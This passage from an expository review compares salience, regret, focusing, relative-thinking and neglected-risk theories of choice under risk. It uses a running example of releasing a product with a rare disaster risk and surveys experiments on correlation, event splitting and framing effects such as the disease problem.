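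With the rival's system in use, the organisation could regret either decision almost equally, but its own disaster is twice as likely. The manager releases if *r* is below about 1.06. When *r* is between 1.03 and 1.06, the rival's system therefore changes the decision from withholding to releasing, as it does for the rank-based local thinker. A manager with a stronger aversion to regret withholds in both situations.

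Regret theory also produces the Allais paradox. With the same *c* and *Q*, anyone whose *r* is above about 1.10 takes the certain $2,400 but prefers the riskier gamble when neither option is certain and the two are independent. If a single draw settles both gambles, the paradox disappears, as it does in salience theory. Lanzani (2019), in *Axiomatic Salience*, points out that prospect theory cannot explain this difference, because each gamble's probabilities are the same in both cases.

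### When regret and salience coincide

Herweg and Müller proved that every original regret theory with the properties above has an equivalent salience theory, which predicts the same choice between any two options. They construct it by dividing the exaggerated difference *Q*(*d*) by the plain difference *d*. The quotient rises with *d*, so it can serve as a salience weight. At *r* = 1.1 it is 2.46 for a difference of 8,000 and 1.26 for a difference of 10, which gives the ratio of 1.95 found above. In such cases, we cannot tell from choices between two options whether the disaster caught the manager's attention or made her fear regret.

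They also proved that salience theory with continuous weights is a special case of the more general regret theory that Loomes and Sugden published in 1987. In that theory, regret can depend on the two payoffs in many ways, as long as one large regret outweighs two smaller ones that span the same gap. Salience theory meets this requirement because of its ordering condition. The result does not fully extend to rank-based weights. A state's rank depends on the payoffs in the other states, so no single regret function fits every choice.

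The original regret theory, however, does not cover the salience function that Bordalo and colleagues use for illustration. With that function, adding a little to both payoffs leaves a state's salience unchanged when one payoff is a gain and the other a loss, but reduces it when both are gains. To match both patterns, *c* would have to be both linear and curved over the same payoffs, which is impossible. This matters when both options would lose nearly the same amount in a disaster. If releasing would lose 8,000 and withholding 7,900, the local thinker underweights the disaster, but a regretful manager with a linear *c* still gives it more weight than the ordinary state, because the payoffs differ by 100 in the disaster and by only 10 in the ordinary state.

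Salience theory's ceiling of 1.43 comes from Bordalo and colleagues' assumption that salience has an upper limit. Comparing payoffs state by state does not require such a ceiling. In the version of salience theory that matches the power form of regret, salience rises with the logarithm of the difference and so has no upper limit.

Both theories have to allow circular choices. Suppose three states are equally likely. Plan A pays 0, 10 and 20 in them, plan B pays 10, 20 and 0, and plan C pays 20, 0 and 10. Each plan offers the same three prizes with the same probabilities. But A beats B by 20 in one state and loses by 10 in the other two, so someone who exaggerates large differences prefers A. For the same reason, she prefers B to C, and C to A. *Correlation Made Simple* (Lanzani, 2023) showed that *transitivity*, the principle that rules out such circles, is the one standard axiom of expected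 utility that a theory must relax to allow correlation effects. Whether real choices follow the predicted direction is unsettled. *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026) found that participants' combined choices went the opposite way, and that a minority of participants accounted for the pattern.

Circular preferences make it hard to extend regret theory to three or more options. Loomes and Sugden suggested averaging an option's comparisons with all the others but never settled how much each comparison should count. In 1994 Quiggin proposed comparing each payoff only with the best one available in that state. Suppose a rushed release pays 9 if all goes well and loses 16,000 in a disaster, and the ordinary release does better in both states. Under Quiggin's rule, the rushed release then cannot affect the choice. In salience theory, adding it can still move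 the rank-based local thinker from withholding to the ordinary release.

### Focusing on wide ranges

Kőszegi and Szeidl, in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, describe options by their attributes, such as a laptop's price and quality. A person maximises

Σ *g*(Δₖ)*u*ₖ,

where *u*ₖ is the utility of attribute *k* and Δₖ is its range, the gap between the best and worst options on that attribute. The function *g* rises with the range, so people focus on whatever differs most. In one of their examples, a buyer can pay $899 at once or $39 a month for 24 months, which comes to $936. The large single payment attracts more focus than any of the small ones, so the buyer may choose the dearer plan.

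Kőszegi and Szeidl built the model for choices without risk, and its prediction about a rare disaster depends on what counts as an attribute. Their example is a cigarette that slightly raises the chance of lung cancer. If each state is an attribute, people focus on the large loss in the cancer state, which puts them off smoking. If the attribute is expected utility, the cigarette barely changes it, and people give the danger too little weight.

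These answers give very different scores for the release decision. Let *g*(Δ) be Δ^0.1. If each state is an attribute, the ranges are 10 and 8,000. When we also multiply each state's term by its probability, releasing scores −7.1, the same as for a regretful manager with *r* = 1.1. If the attributes are instead the expected benefit of 9.99 and the expected harm of 8, the benefit has the wider range and releasing scores 2.7, which is higher than its expected value of 1.99. Spreading that expected harm evenly over 1,000 people, and treating the harm to each person as a separate attribute, would cut the weighted harm from 9.8 to 4.9.

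Kőszegi and Szeidl think that states are the natural attributes when a problem lists them, as in a choice between lotteries, and that expected utilities are more natural in decisions like smoking. By that reasoning, a memo that lists the disaster as a separate outcome would encourage readers to overweight it, and one that reports only an expected cost of 8 would encourage them to underweight it. Kőszegi and Szeidl leave a model that combines both kinds of attribute for future work.

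### Relative thinking

Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, use a formula of the same form but assume the opposite, that the weight falls as the range widens. A $5,000 difference in salary looks larger among jobs that pay between $108,000 and $113,000 than among jobs that pay between $68,000 and $153,000.

They give the example of a person who values a day off at $1,000 and is indifferent between job X, with a salary of $100,000 and 199 days off, and job Y, with $110,000 and 189 days off. Adding job Z, with $120,000 and 119 days off, widens the range of days off from 10 to 80. The 10 days lost by taking Y rather than X then look minor, so the person prefers Y. In the focusing model, the wider range instead draws attention to days off, so the person prefers X. Both ideas have some experimental support. Bushong and colleagues found that wider ranges made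 people less sensitive to fixed differences, while Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström, in *Differences Attract*, found that people chose an option more often when added options widened the gap on its strongest attribute.

For risky choices, Bushong and colleagues take each option's average outcome, extend it up and down by half the expected gap between two independent draws from that option, and calculate the range from the results. They wanted an outcome's effect on the range to approach zero as its probability does. If the range ran from the best possible outcome to the worst, a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance would widen it as much as the same disaster with a one-in-ten chance.

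Suppose the organisation treats benefit and harm as separate dimensions. The range is then about 10 for benefit and 16 for harm. The expected benefit of 9.99 is nearly all of its range, but the expected harm of 8 is only half of its range. Relative thinking therefore gives the harm less weight than the benefit and makes releasing more attractive. With the same ranges, focusing would give the harm more weight.

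Adding the rushed release that loses 16,000 doubles the range of harm to 32. The ordinary release's expected harm is now only a quarter of the range, so a relative thinker gives it less weight. Someone who focuses on wide ranges gives it more weight because the range has grown. If the organisation instead treats every payoff as money in a single dimension, all payoffs get the same weight and relative thinking has no effect.

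Bushong and colleagues see the two forces as compatible. A wide range may draw attention to a dimension and also make each difference within it look small. They suggest that relative thinking may dominate when options differ on two dimensions, and focusing when they differ on many. The prediction for a disaster would then depend on how many dimensions the decision-maker has in mind.

### Risks that do not come to mind

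A disaster can also have no influence because nobody thinks of it. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny modelled this in *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (2012). In their model the economy may grow, slow down or fall into recession, and recession is the least likely. Investors consider only the two most likely states, so they ignore recession. If *K* is the set of states they consider, each state *s* in *K* gets the weight *p*ₛ / Σ *p*ᵣ, where the sum covers only *K*, and every other state gets zero.

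The investors want safe assets, so banks create securities that pay reliably in growth and in a slowdown but not in a recession. Because buyers overlook the possibility of a recession, banks issue too many of these securities. When news reminds investors of the neglected risk, they rush back to traditional safe assets and the price of the new securities collapses. This can happen even if nobody has borrowed to buy them.

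A manager who considers only the ordinary outcome values releasing at 10. If a colleague then mentions the disaster, her valuation falls to 1.99 if she uses expected value, and to −57.6 if she uses Tversky and Kahneman's weights. She could therefore go from neglecting the disaster to heavily overweighting it without any change in the risk.

Neglect can also favour avoiding the risk. When the rival's system is in use, the rival's failure is the least likely of the three states. A manager who ignores that state gives releasing a score of −2.01 and withholds, although releasing has the higher expected value. The rank-based local thinker releases because the rival's failure is the most salient state.

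In a 2015 paper, also on neglected risks, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny explain why the neglect can last. A run of good news makes investors think of a good state of the economy, and a few pieces of bad news do not change this. Enough bad news then changes their beliefs abruptly. Lee and colleagues study a related case, in which people regard an event as impossible although it has a small, constant probability. In their model, longer experience brings a person's estimates closer to her own distorted picture of the world, but the picture stays distorted. Unlike Tversky and Kahneman, they assume that people underweight rare losses.

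### The theories compared

The table covers the versions described in this section and the previous one. An added option means one that the person does not choose.

| Theory | Does correlation matter? | Does an added option matter? | Does wording matter? | Can it underweight a rare disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salience theory | Yes | Yes, by changing the average payoff of the other options | Yes, if it changes where people count from or which payoffs they notice | Yes, if the alternative has a similar loss |
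| Cumulative prospect theory | No | No, if the reference point is fixed | Yes, through the reference point | No, if the disaster is the option's worst outcome |
| Regret theory | Yes | Yes, but Quiggin's rule excludes options that another beats in every state | Only if it changes which payoffs people compare | Yes, if the options' losses are nearly equal |
| Focusing | Yes, if states are the attributes | Yes, if it widens a range | Yes, if it changes the attributes | Yes, if expected harm is the attribute |
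| Relative thinking | No | Yes, if it widens a range | Only if it changes the dimensions or the options considered | Yes, if the range of harm is wide |
| Neglected risk | Only by changing which states are most likely | Not in the basic model | Yes, if it brings the disaster to mind | Yes, with a weight of zero |

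## Experiments that change the alternatives

Salience theory and regret theory imply that an outcome can gain or lose weight when only the other option changes. Cumulative prospect theory rules this out as long as the reference point stays fixed. Some experimenters have tested these predictions by asking people to price a gamble first alone and then beside another gamble. Others have kept both options' payoffs and probabilities the same and changed only which payoffs occur together.

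### Long shots against a sure amount

Bordalo and colleagues began with a looser test, asking people to choose between a sure amount and a gamble with the same expected value. The gamble could always leave people $20 below the sure amount, and its possible gain was larger when it was less likely. A 1 percent chance of a gain, for example, came with a gain of $1,980. Each of the 35 choices received at least 70 responses, and participants answered about five on average. For 20 of the choices, the table shows the percentage of people who gambled.

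| Sure amount | 1% chance of gain | 5% chance | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 15 | 20 | 12 | 25 |
| $100 | 58 | 54 | 40 | 30 |
| $400 | 60 | 58 | 44 | 30 |
| $2,100 | 83 | 65 | 48 | 38 |
| $10,500 | 83 | 65 | 50 | 33 |

The 1 percent column fits salience theory well. When the sure amount is $20, the gamble most likely pays nothing. With θ = 0.1, the contrast between $0 and $20 has a salience of 0.995, slightly more than the 0.980 for $2,000 and $20, so the local thinker underweights the chance of winning. When the sure amount is $10,500, the gamble most likely pays $10,480, which is close to the sure amount. The possible $12,480 stands out more, so the local thinker overweights the same 1 percent chance.

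The $20 row is harder to explain with prospect theory. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a 1 percent chance of $2,000 is worth about $74, so the theory predicts that people will prefer it to $20, but only 15 percent did. That prediction depends on how quickly the value of each extra dollar falls as the amount grows. Bordalo and colleagues note that Wu and Gonzalez (1996) estimated much stronger curvature, with value close to the square root of the amount. If we use the square root and keep the same probability weights, prospect theory predicts both the refusal at $20 and the acceptance at $10,500.

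The choices also don't isolate the effect of the alternative, because when the sure amount rose, both of the gamble's payoffs rose by the same sum. Bordalo and colleagues do not present them as a formal test. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster ran a similar experiment with 62 students and real payments, and found that adding 20 units to every payoff increased the share who gambled by 14.5 percentage points. They accept that prospect theory can explain this result too.

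### Pricing a gamble alone or beside another

Preference reversals allow a more direct test because the gamble stays the same and only what it is compared with changes. Bordalo and colleagues used a pair of gambles that had produced many reversals in earlier work. The safer one offers a 97 percent chance of $4, and the riskier one offers a 31 percent chance of $16. People often choose the safer gamble but price the riskier one higher.

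A local thinker who prices a gamble alone compares it with having nothing. The prize then stands out and is overweighted, more so when it is less likely. When the two gambles are side by side, the local thinker also notices the states in which the safer one pays $4 and the riskier one pays nothing. At δ = 0.7, the local thinker values the safer gamble at about $3.90 either way, but the riskier one at about $6.30 when it is priced alone and $4.00 when the two are priced together.

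The participants' prices moved in this direction, though by less. Among people who chose the safer gamble, the average prices were 4.6 for the safer gamble and 5.2 for the riskier one when each was shown alone. When the two were shown side by side, the averages were 4.3 and 4.1, so the gamble these people chose now also had the higher price. Each person priced each gamble only once, and different people priced it in different settings, so nobody could adjust a second price to match the first. Another group, who priced the gambles without choosing between them, gave similar results.

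This suggests that the alternative has an effect, but the prices were noisy. The safer gamble can never pay more than $4, so an average price of 4.6 means some people misunderstood the task or answered carelessly. The side-by-side difference of 0.2 is small, and the reversal appears only in comparisons between different groups of people. Bordalo and colleagues also cite a 1989 experiment by Cox and Epstein in which people compared the gambles directly. Reversals still occurred, but about equally often in each direction, as they would if people's valuations simply fluctuated.

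### The Allais paradox with one draw or two

Salience theory's most distinctive prediction is that the Allais paradox disappears when a single draw settles both gambles. People should then make the same choice whether the 0.66 chance that both gambles share pays $2,400 or nothing.

Bordalo and colleagues presented both problems in this correlated form, and 80 percent of participants made the same choice in each. 73 percent of all participants took the safer option both times. Only 9 percent showed the Allais pattern, and 11 percent switched in the opposite direction. When the experimenters displayed the gambles as independent, with all four combinations of payoffs listed, 35 percent switched as the theory predicts. The result for correlated gambles also held when they described the correlation in words or replaced the lotteries with uncertain real-world events.

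An older experiment by Kahneman and Tversky fits the same pattern. They told people that a game had a 75 percent chance of ending at once with no prize, and asked them to choose in advance which gamble to play if it continued. The first stage cuts the chance of winning either gamble to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. This did not make people more willing to take the riskier gamble, though a similar cut does in Allais's other problem. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people ignore the stage that both gambles share. In salience theory, the shared state does not affect the choice because both options pay the same in it.

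Other researchers then varied correlation more systematically. In *The Role of Salience and Attention in Choice under Risk* (2016), Frydman and Mormann found that people took less risk as the correlation between two gambles rose. In *Risk and Rationality* (2021), Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto used several versions of both Allais problems and changed which payoffs occurred together. They concluded that probability weighting and the effect of the choice set are both needed to explain people's choices.

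### Matched gambles that differ only in shape

Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster tested correlation without using the Allais paradox. They paired gambles with the same average payoff and variance. In one pair, both gambles average 108. The *downside gamble* pays 135 with 64 percent probability and 60 otherwise, and the *upside gamble* pays 81 with 64 percent probability and 156 otherwise. They presented each pair in two versions.

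| Version | Probability | Downside gamble pays | Upside gamble pays | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 36% | 60 | 156 | 96 |
| Opposed | 64% | 135 | 81 | 54 |
| Aligned | 36% | 60 | 81 | 21 |
| Aligned | 28% | 135 | 81 | 54 |
| Aligned | 36% | 135 | 156 | 21 |

The widest gap between the payoffs favours the upside gamble in the opposed version and the downside gamble in the aligned version. Salience theory therefore predicts that fewer people will choose the upside gamble in the aligned version, while prospect theory predicts no difference.

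Among 79 students, about 60 percent chose the upside gamble in the opposed version, and the share was 13.5 percentage points lower in the aligned version. After a referee asked for a replication, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster preregistered one with another 113 participants and found a drop of 12.1 points. Across both groups, 77 percent of participants switched at least as often in the predicted direction as against it, a figure that includes people who never switched.

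The experiment also included more lopsided pairs, which come closer to the problem of a rare disaster. In one, the downside gamble had a 10 percent chance of paying nothing and a 90 percent chance of paying 120. Participants chose the upside gamble more than 90 percent of the time in such pairs, and correlation made no clear difference. The theory predicted this too, since the widest gaps favour the upside gamble in both versions. The correlation effect therefore appeared only in pairs whose less likely outcome had a 36 percent chance.

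### The problem of event splitting

All of these correlation experiments share a possible flaw. When experimenters change which payoffs occur together, they usually also change how many entries people see. In the table above, the aligned version lists the downside gamble's 135 twice and the upside gamble's 81 twice, but the opposed version lists each only once. If people give more weight to a payoff because it appears more often, the downside gamble will look better in the aligned version even if correlation has no effect.

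The Allais experiments have the same difficulty. The riskier gamble's prize appears in one of the three columns needed to show correlated gambles in a table, but in two of the four needed for independent gambles. Seeing the prize twice could make the riskier gamble more attractive, and salience theory predicts the same effect from the change in correlation. Bruhin and colleagues sometimes listed the payoffs of independent gambles separately instead of in a shared table, but then the correlated version had the extra entries, which again favoured the predicted choice.

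Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, separated the two influences in an experiment with 296 undergraduates in Beijing. About half saw displays like those in the earlier experiments, in which the number of columns changed with the correlation. The others always saw five columns. The displays for a problem close to Kahneman and Tversky's were roughly as follows.

| Probability | 11% | 22% | 44% | 22% | 1% |
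|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier gamble | 125 | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safer gamble, correlated | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Safer gamble, independent | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

In both versions, the safer gamble's 120 appears three times and its 0 appears twice, and the probabilities at the top are the same. Only the positions of a 120 and a 0 change, trading places between two equally likely columns. Any difference in choices must therefore come from correlation (or chance), not from event splitting.

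Loewenfeld and Zheng used three problems of this type. The table below gives the increase in Allais-type choices, in percentage points, when the gambles went from correlated to independent. Each figure is net of people who switched the opposite way, so random switching should cancel out.

| Chance of the riskier gamble's worst payoff when the alternative is certain | Effect of correlation alone | Additional effect of event splitting |
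|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 35 |
| 5% | −1 | 26 |
| 10% | −14 | 42 |
| All three problems together | −1 | 34 |

Event splitting had a large effect in every problem. Correlation had the predicted effect only in the problem with a 1 percent chance, where the Allais pattern rose from 16 to 27 percent of participants. In the problem with a 10 percent chance, the pattern fell from 16 to 3 percent.

Salience theory's prediction held in the problem with the rarest outcome, arguably the one that matters for catastrophes, but the evidence is weak. The result is barely significant (p = 0.049), and it is one of three. After a simple correction for running three tests, it would no longer be significant, but the result in the wrong direction (p = 0.012) would be. The theory cannot explain that result with a different choice of δ, because no value of δ makes a local thinker switch away from the riskier gamble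 in the 10 percent problem when the gambles become independent. A local thinker with δ = 0.7 takes the riskier gamble in both versions, and one with δ below about 0.67 switches to it.

Loewenfeld and Zheng had planned to analyse the three problems only together. They reported each problem separately after seeing how much the results differed, so only the pooled figure of about −1 follows their original plan.

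### Why splitting an outcome matters

Salience theory predicts that event splitting has no effect, and Bordalo and colleagues rely on this to justify using the shortest possible list of states. If people do respond to the number of entries, the theory omits a factor that affected choices far more than correlation did in the Beijing experiment.

Event splitting also weakens the case for preferring salience theory to prospect theory. Prospect theory can explain many of the same choices between gambles and sure amounts, so the effect of correlation was supposed to distinguish them. But cumulative prospect theory can't explain event splitting either, because it combines the probabilities of events with the same payoff before assigning weights.

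One possible explanation is that people weight each entry separately. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains, a single 33 percent chance gets a weight of about 0.33, while separate chances of 11 and 22 percent get about 0.20 and 0.27, or 0.47 in total. The same prize therefore gets about 40 percent more weight when a table splits its probability between two columns. Loewenfeld and Zheng leave open whether people react to the number of entries or to the smaller probabilities printed beside them.

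If this reasoning extends to rare losses, the layout of a risk assessment could affect a decision. Suppose an assessor lists the 0.001 chance of disaster in the release example as two causes with a probability of 0.0005 each. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses, the two causes have a combined weight of 0.0105, about a quarter more than the 0.0084 for a single entry. None of the correlation experiments described here involved losses this rare, so the increase is only an illustration.

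### An old dispute and its replications

Tests of regret theory had the same problem three decades earlier. In the 1980s, several experiments appeared to show the correlation effects that the theory predicts, but Starmer and Sugden (1993) pointed out that those experiments had also changed the number of entries. Loewenfeld and Zheng recount that when Starmer and Sugden controlled for event splitting, these effects became much weaker and were no longer statistically significant. Loewenfeld and Zheng modelled their own design on Starmer and Sugden's experiment.

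They also repeated Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's experiment with the upside and downside gambles, but the results were less clear. With the original display, choices shifted in the opposite direction to the one predicted. For the less lopsided pairs, people chose the upside gamble 42 percent of the time in the opposed version and 56 percent in the aligned one. When both versions were shown with three columns, the shares were 51 and 53 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

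Loewenfeld and Zheng conclude that event splitting probably drove the shift in their first group, but it cannot have worked the way they propose for the Allais problems. The aligned display repeats the upside gamble's low payoff and the downside gamble's high payoff. If repeating a payoff gave it more weight, fewer people should have chosen the upside gamble in that version, but more did. The Beijing results therefore count against salience theory here, but they don't support a simple rule that repeated payoffs get more weight.

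Loewenfeld and Zheng summarise two other teams' versions of this test. Ostermair (2021), working independently, reproduced the original shift. When he held the number of entries constant, he found a correlation effect that contradicted both salience theory and regret theory. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster ran their own test in 2021, after an exchange with Loewenfeld and Zheng, and reproduced their earlier result. When they controlled for event splitting, they found no consistent correlation effect. None of the three teams found the effect that salience theory predicts under that control.

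Loewenfeld and Zheng could not explain why only they failed to reproduce the original shift. Their participants were Chinese rather than German, faced 35 choices instead of 12, and saw the columns in random order. They could also read the probability of each state on the screen, whereas the original participants saw only which numbers on a wheel of fortune belonged to each state. If such details can reverse the result, the preference between these gambles may not be stable enough to reveal much about anyone's decision weights.

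The effect of event splitting seems more robust in the Allais paradox. According to Loewenfeld and Zheng, Ostermair found in 2022 that it persists even when people judge the probabilities for themselves. This is closer to the situation of a manager facing a rare disaster, who seldom has exact odds.

### What remains of the case for salience

Salience theorists had recognised this problem before the Beijing experiment. In *Violations of First-Order Stochastic Dominance as Salience Effects*, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster (2015) noted that splitting events can lead people to choose an option that is plainly worse than another. They accepted that standard salience theory cannot account for this and proposed a version that can. The revised theory could fit the event-splitting results, but it would still need separate evidence of correlation effects.

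A different kind of experiment has since produced evidence for salience theory. In *Testing for Salience Effects in Choices Under Risk*, Nielsen, Sebald and Sørensen (2025) asked people to divide money between a risky investment and a safe one. They varied how large the ratio between payoffs appeared while keeping the real consequences of each decision equivalent. Most other theories predict no effect from this change. Participants' decisions closely matched a version of salience theory with continuous weights.

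A safe investment pays the same in every state, so correlation cannot explain that result. The experiment supports the idea that apparent contrast affects risky decisions. It gives less support to the claim disputed in the debate over event splitting, that people compare two uncertain options state by state.

Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, asked how few simple rules could account for large collections of existing choices. One rule is to choose the option favoured by the largest payoff contrast. Others are to choose the option with the better most likely payoff, or to avoid the largest possible missed gain, a simple form of regret. For each choice a person made, Seror found every rule that would have led to it. He then scored from 0 to 1 how far a single rule, or a few rules, could cover all of that person's choices.

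The largest dataset came from 686 people who each made between 400 and 560 choices. The average score was 0.545, but about 0.52 of that was automatic, because Seror had included one rule that always picks the left option and one that always picks the right, so that at least one rule fits every choice. On average, people scored 0.028 above the floor that these two rules set for them. The salience rule alone accounted for about 40 percent of that excess, more than any other single rule. Adding the rule about the most likely payoff brought the total to 71 percent, and adding regret brought it to 82 percent.

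These percentages are less impressive given how small the excess is. In two other collections it was even smaller, at 0.015 and 0.006. Seror also left out probability weighting, because it requires fitting a curve to each person's choices and he wanted rules without adjustable parameters. However, he compared people's scores with those that a fitted version of cumulative prospect theory would generate. In the largest collection, about 62 percent of people had scores too high for that theory to explain, but the proportion fell to 23 percent when he also allowed for chance in which problems people had faced. His results show that salience is a useful summary of some choices, but not that changing one option alters the weight given to another option's outcomes.

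### Options that nobody chooses

A *decoy* is an option that few people would choose, added to change how they choose among the others. Salience theory predicts that a decoy can reverse the ranking of two gambles, as the rushed release did for the local thinker. Bordalo and colleagues derived such an effect in 2012 but did not test it in that paper. Their Allais experiment offered two options at a time, as did the experiments by Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster, Bruhin and colleagues, and Loewenfeld and Zheng. Evidence about correlation between two gambles, whether for or against the theory, therefore does not test its prediction about decoys.

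A *phantom* option, a decoy that people can see but cannot choose, would be especially informative because it would show whether people respond to contrast itself or to the prospect of having passed up something better. Loewenfeld and Zheng, crediting a referee, note that such an option should affect choices under salience theory but not under regret theory.

For the release decision, a phantom might be a reckless plan that the organisation has already ruled out. If describing that plan in the same memo as the ordinary release makes the release look safer, salience theory can explain the change, but regret theory cannot, because nobody can regret passing up a plan that was never available.

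### From laboratory gambles to disasters

The rarest outcome in the experiments whose probabilities appear above had a 1 percent chance, ten times that of the disaster in the release example. The predictions of salience theory and probability weighting differ most for events with less than a 1 percent chance.

Participants had little reason to think hard about even a 1 percent chance. In the Beijing experiment, the 120 units at stake in the rarest state were worth 60 yuan, and the experimenters paid out only one of each person's 35 choices. Someone who ignored that state in one choice would have lost less than 0.02 yuan on average. Participants earned about 41 yuan in total, and those in Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's correlation experiment earned about €18. An organisation facing a possible disaster has much stronger reasons to examine the unlikely state, and may be more careful or more afraid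 when it does.

The experiments with upside and downside gambles also had no payoffs below zero, so no one could lose money. The same is true of the Allais problems and the 35 choices between gambles and sure amounts. If value is proportional to money, salience theory's reflection condition implies that people's attitudes to risk fully reverse when gains become losses. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge a 2005 finding by Laury and Holt that the reversal is only partial and weakens as the amounts grow. Results from small gains are therefore an especially uncertain guide to very large losses.

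## Experiments that change the description

In the correlation experiments, event splitting was mostly an unwanted change of description. Other experimenters have deliberately changed descriptions by restating an outcome, a probability or a period of exposure while trying to keep the options the same.

### Lives saved and lives lost

The disease problem is the best known of these experiments. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave its two versions to separate groups of students. Of the 152 who read that the certain option would save 200 of 600 people, 72 percent preferred it to a one-third chance of saving everyone. Of the 155 who read that 400 people would die under the certain option, 22 percent chose it.

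Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Kahneman later said that public-health officials showed it too, and that they fell into an embarrassed silence when they saw their group's answers (recounted in Gaines, 2025, *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*).

In prospect theory, the wording changes the reference point, and each additional life matters less as gains or losses grow. Someone who reads about lives saved starts from 600 deaths and sees each survivor as a gain. Saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so the certain option looks better. Someone who reads about deaths starts from zero deaths and sees each death as a loss. Losing 400 people feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so the gamble looks better.

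Chances of one-third and two-thirds are much larger than the chance of a rare disaster. For small probabilities, cumulative prospect theory predicts that the usual framing effect reverses, because people who overweight small chances should be cautious about a possible loss and gamble on a possible gain. In 1999 Kühberger and colleagues tested this by pooling the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found only partial support. The usual framing effect did not reverse at low probabilities.

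### How large the effect is

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the disease problem with 6,271 people in 36 samples from several countries. The effect, measured as Cohen's *d* (a standardised difference between two groups), was 0.60, with a 99 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.67, compared with 1.13 in the original experiment. If people divide about evenly between the options overall, 0.60 means a gap of roughly 29 percentage points between the two groups, compared with 50 in 1981. The effect was statistically significant in 86 percent of the samples and never significant in the opposite direction. It was about as strong online as in laboratories, and in other countries as in the United States.

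Having seen the problem before doesn't seem to weaken the effect. In *Online panels in social science research*, about a quarter of the workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, said they had seen it before, but the effect was similar whether or not they had. In the main sample, 73.7 percent of workers chose the certain option when it was described in terms of lives saved, and 41.0 percent chose it when it was described in terms of deaths.

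Gaines wondered whether people would choose more carefully when the disease was real. In autumn 2020, he asked 1,000 Americans to choose between two ways of loosening pandemic restrictions, with up to 600 deaths a week at stake in their state. One wording described the outcomes as lives saved and the other as deaths, but choices differed by only about 5 points between them, which was not significant. The wording about saving lives mentioned 200 "of those 600 people", which may have reminded readers of the other 400. However, his results differed most from the original experiment's in the wording about deaths.

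Respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID showed a gap of about 20 points, although there were too few of them for a reliable result. If realism had removed the effect, the gap should have been smallest among people close to the pandemic. Gaines also compared his finding with 11 other estimates from the pandemic. Most were at least as large as the effect Klein and colleagues had found, so his null result is the exception.

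### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

The psychologist David Mandel has questioned whether the two versions describe the same options. "200 people will be saved" might mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" that at least 400 will die. On that reading, the certain option could turn out better than stated in the first version and worse than stated in the second, so someone who prefers it only in the first version would be consistent.

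Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". *Exactly* (Simmons and Nelson, 2013) reports his results and an attempt to replicate them. With the original wording, 58 percent of Mandel's participants chose the certain option when it was described as saving lives, and 26 percent when it was described as letting people die. With "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 percent. The gap was half as large, but with only about 38 people in each group, the reduction could easily have been due to chance. Simmons and Nelson used about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect with "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had also used the word in a yearly class exercise. Over two years, 63 percent of 250 students chose to save 200 people, while 25 percent chose to let 400 die.

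In a separate experiment, Mandel found that the effect appeared among people who took the numbers to mean "at least" but not among those who took them as exact. How readers interpret the numbers may therefore matter, even if adding one word does not reliably change that interpretation.

Describing both halves of every outcome removes the ambiguity more thoroughly. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, did this with 1,697 American adults, who each faced four problems about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table gives the percentage who chose the gamble when its description was complete, with the wording shown in terms of the original disease problem.

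| Description of the certain option | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| 200 are saved / 400 die | 23.8 | 47.5 |
| 200 are saved and 400 are not / 200 do not die and 400 die | 25.0 | 34.9 |
| 400 are not saved / 200 do not die | 35.2 | 25.5 |

Complete descriptions reduced the gap from 23.7 points to 9.9. The ambiguity that Mandel identified cannot easily explain the remaining gap, because the complete descriptions said what would happen to everyone. Most earlier experiments had found no effect with complete descriptions, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants.

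The effect depends on which half of an outcome is mentioned. In the last row, the "saved" wording mentions only the people who are not saved, the "die" wording mentions only those who do not die, and the effect reverses. DeKay's results fit the idea that people respond to whether a description sounds good, bad or mixed. To explain the remaining 10 points, he suggested that "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no people will be saved". He added this version of the theory after planning the study, though it also fitted the data from an earlier experiment.

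The release example can be described by its good outcome alone ("999 releases in 1,000 go well") or its bad outcome alone ("one in 1,000 ends in disaster"). DeKay's results suggest that a memo containing both descriptions would reduce the effect of wording on the decision but not eliminate it.

### Removing a risk or reducing it

A description can also make partial protection look complete. Tversky and Kahneman cite an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein about a vaccine that would cut the chance of catching a disease from 20 to 10 percent. People found the vaccine less attractive when they read that it worked in half of all cases than when they read that it worked fully against one of two equally common strains.

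Probability weighting gives one explanation. Suppose the disaster in the release example has two equally likely causes, and a safeguard removes one of them, cutting the probability of disaster from 0.001 to 0.0005. On Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve for losses, this lowers the disaster's decision weight from 0.0084 to 0.0052, a reduction of 0.0032. Someone who considers the removed cause separately sees a risk with a weight of 0.0052 fall to zero. The safeguard seems about 65 percent more valuable to them than to someone who considers the total risk, although it prevents the same number of disasters.

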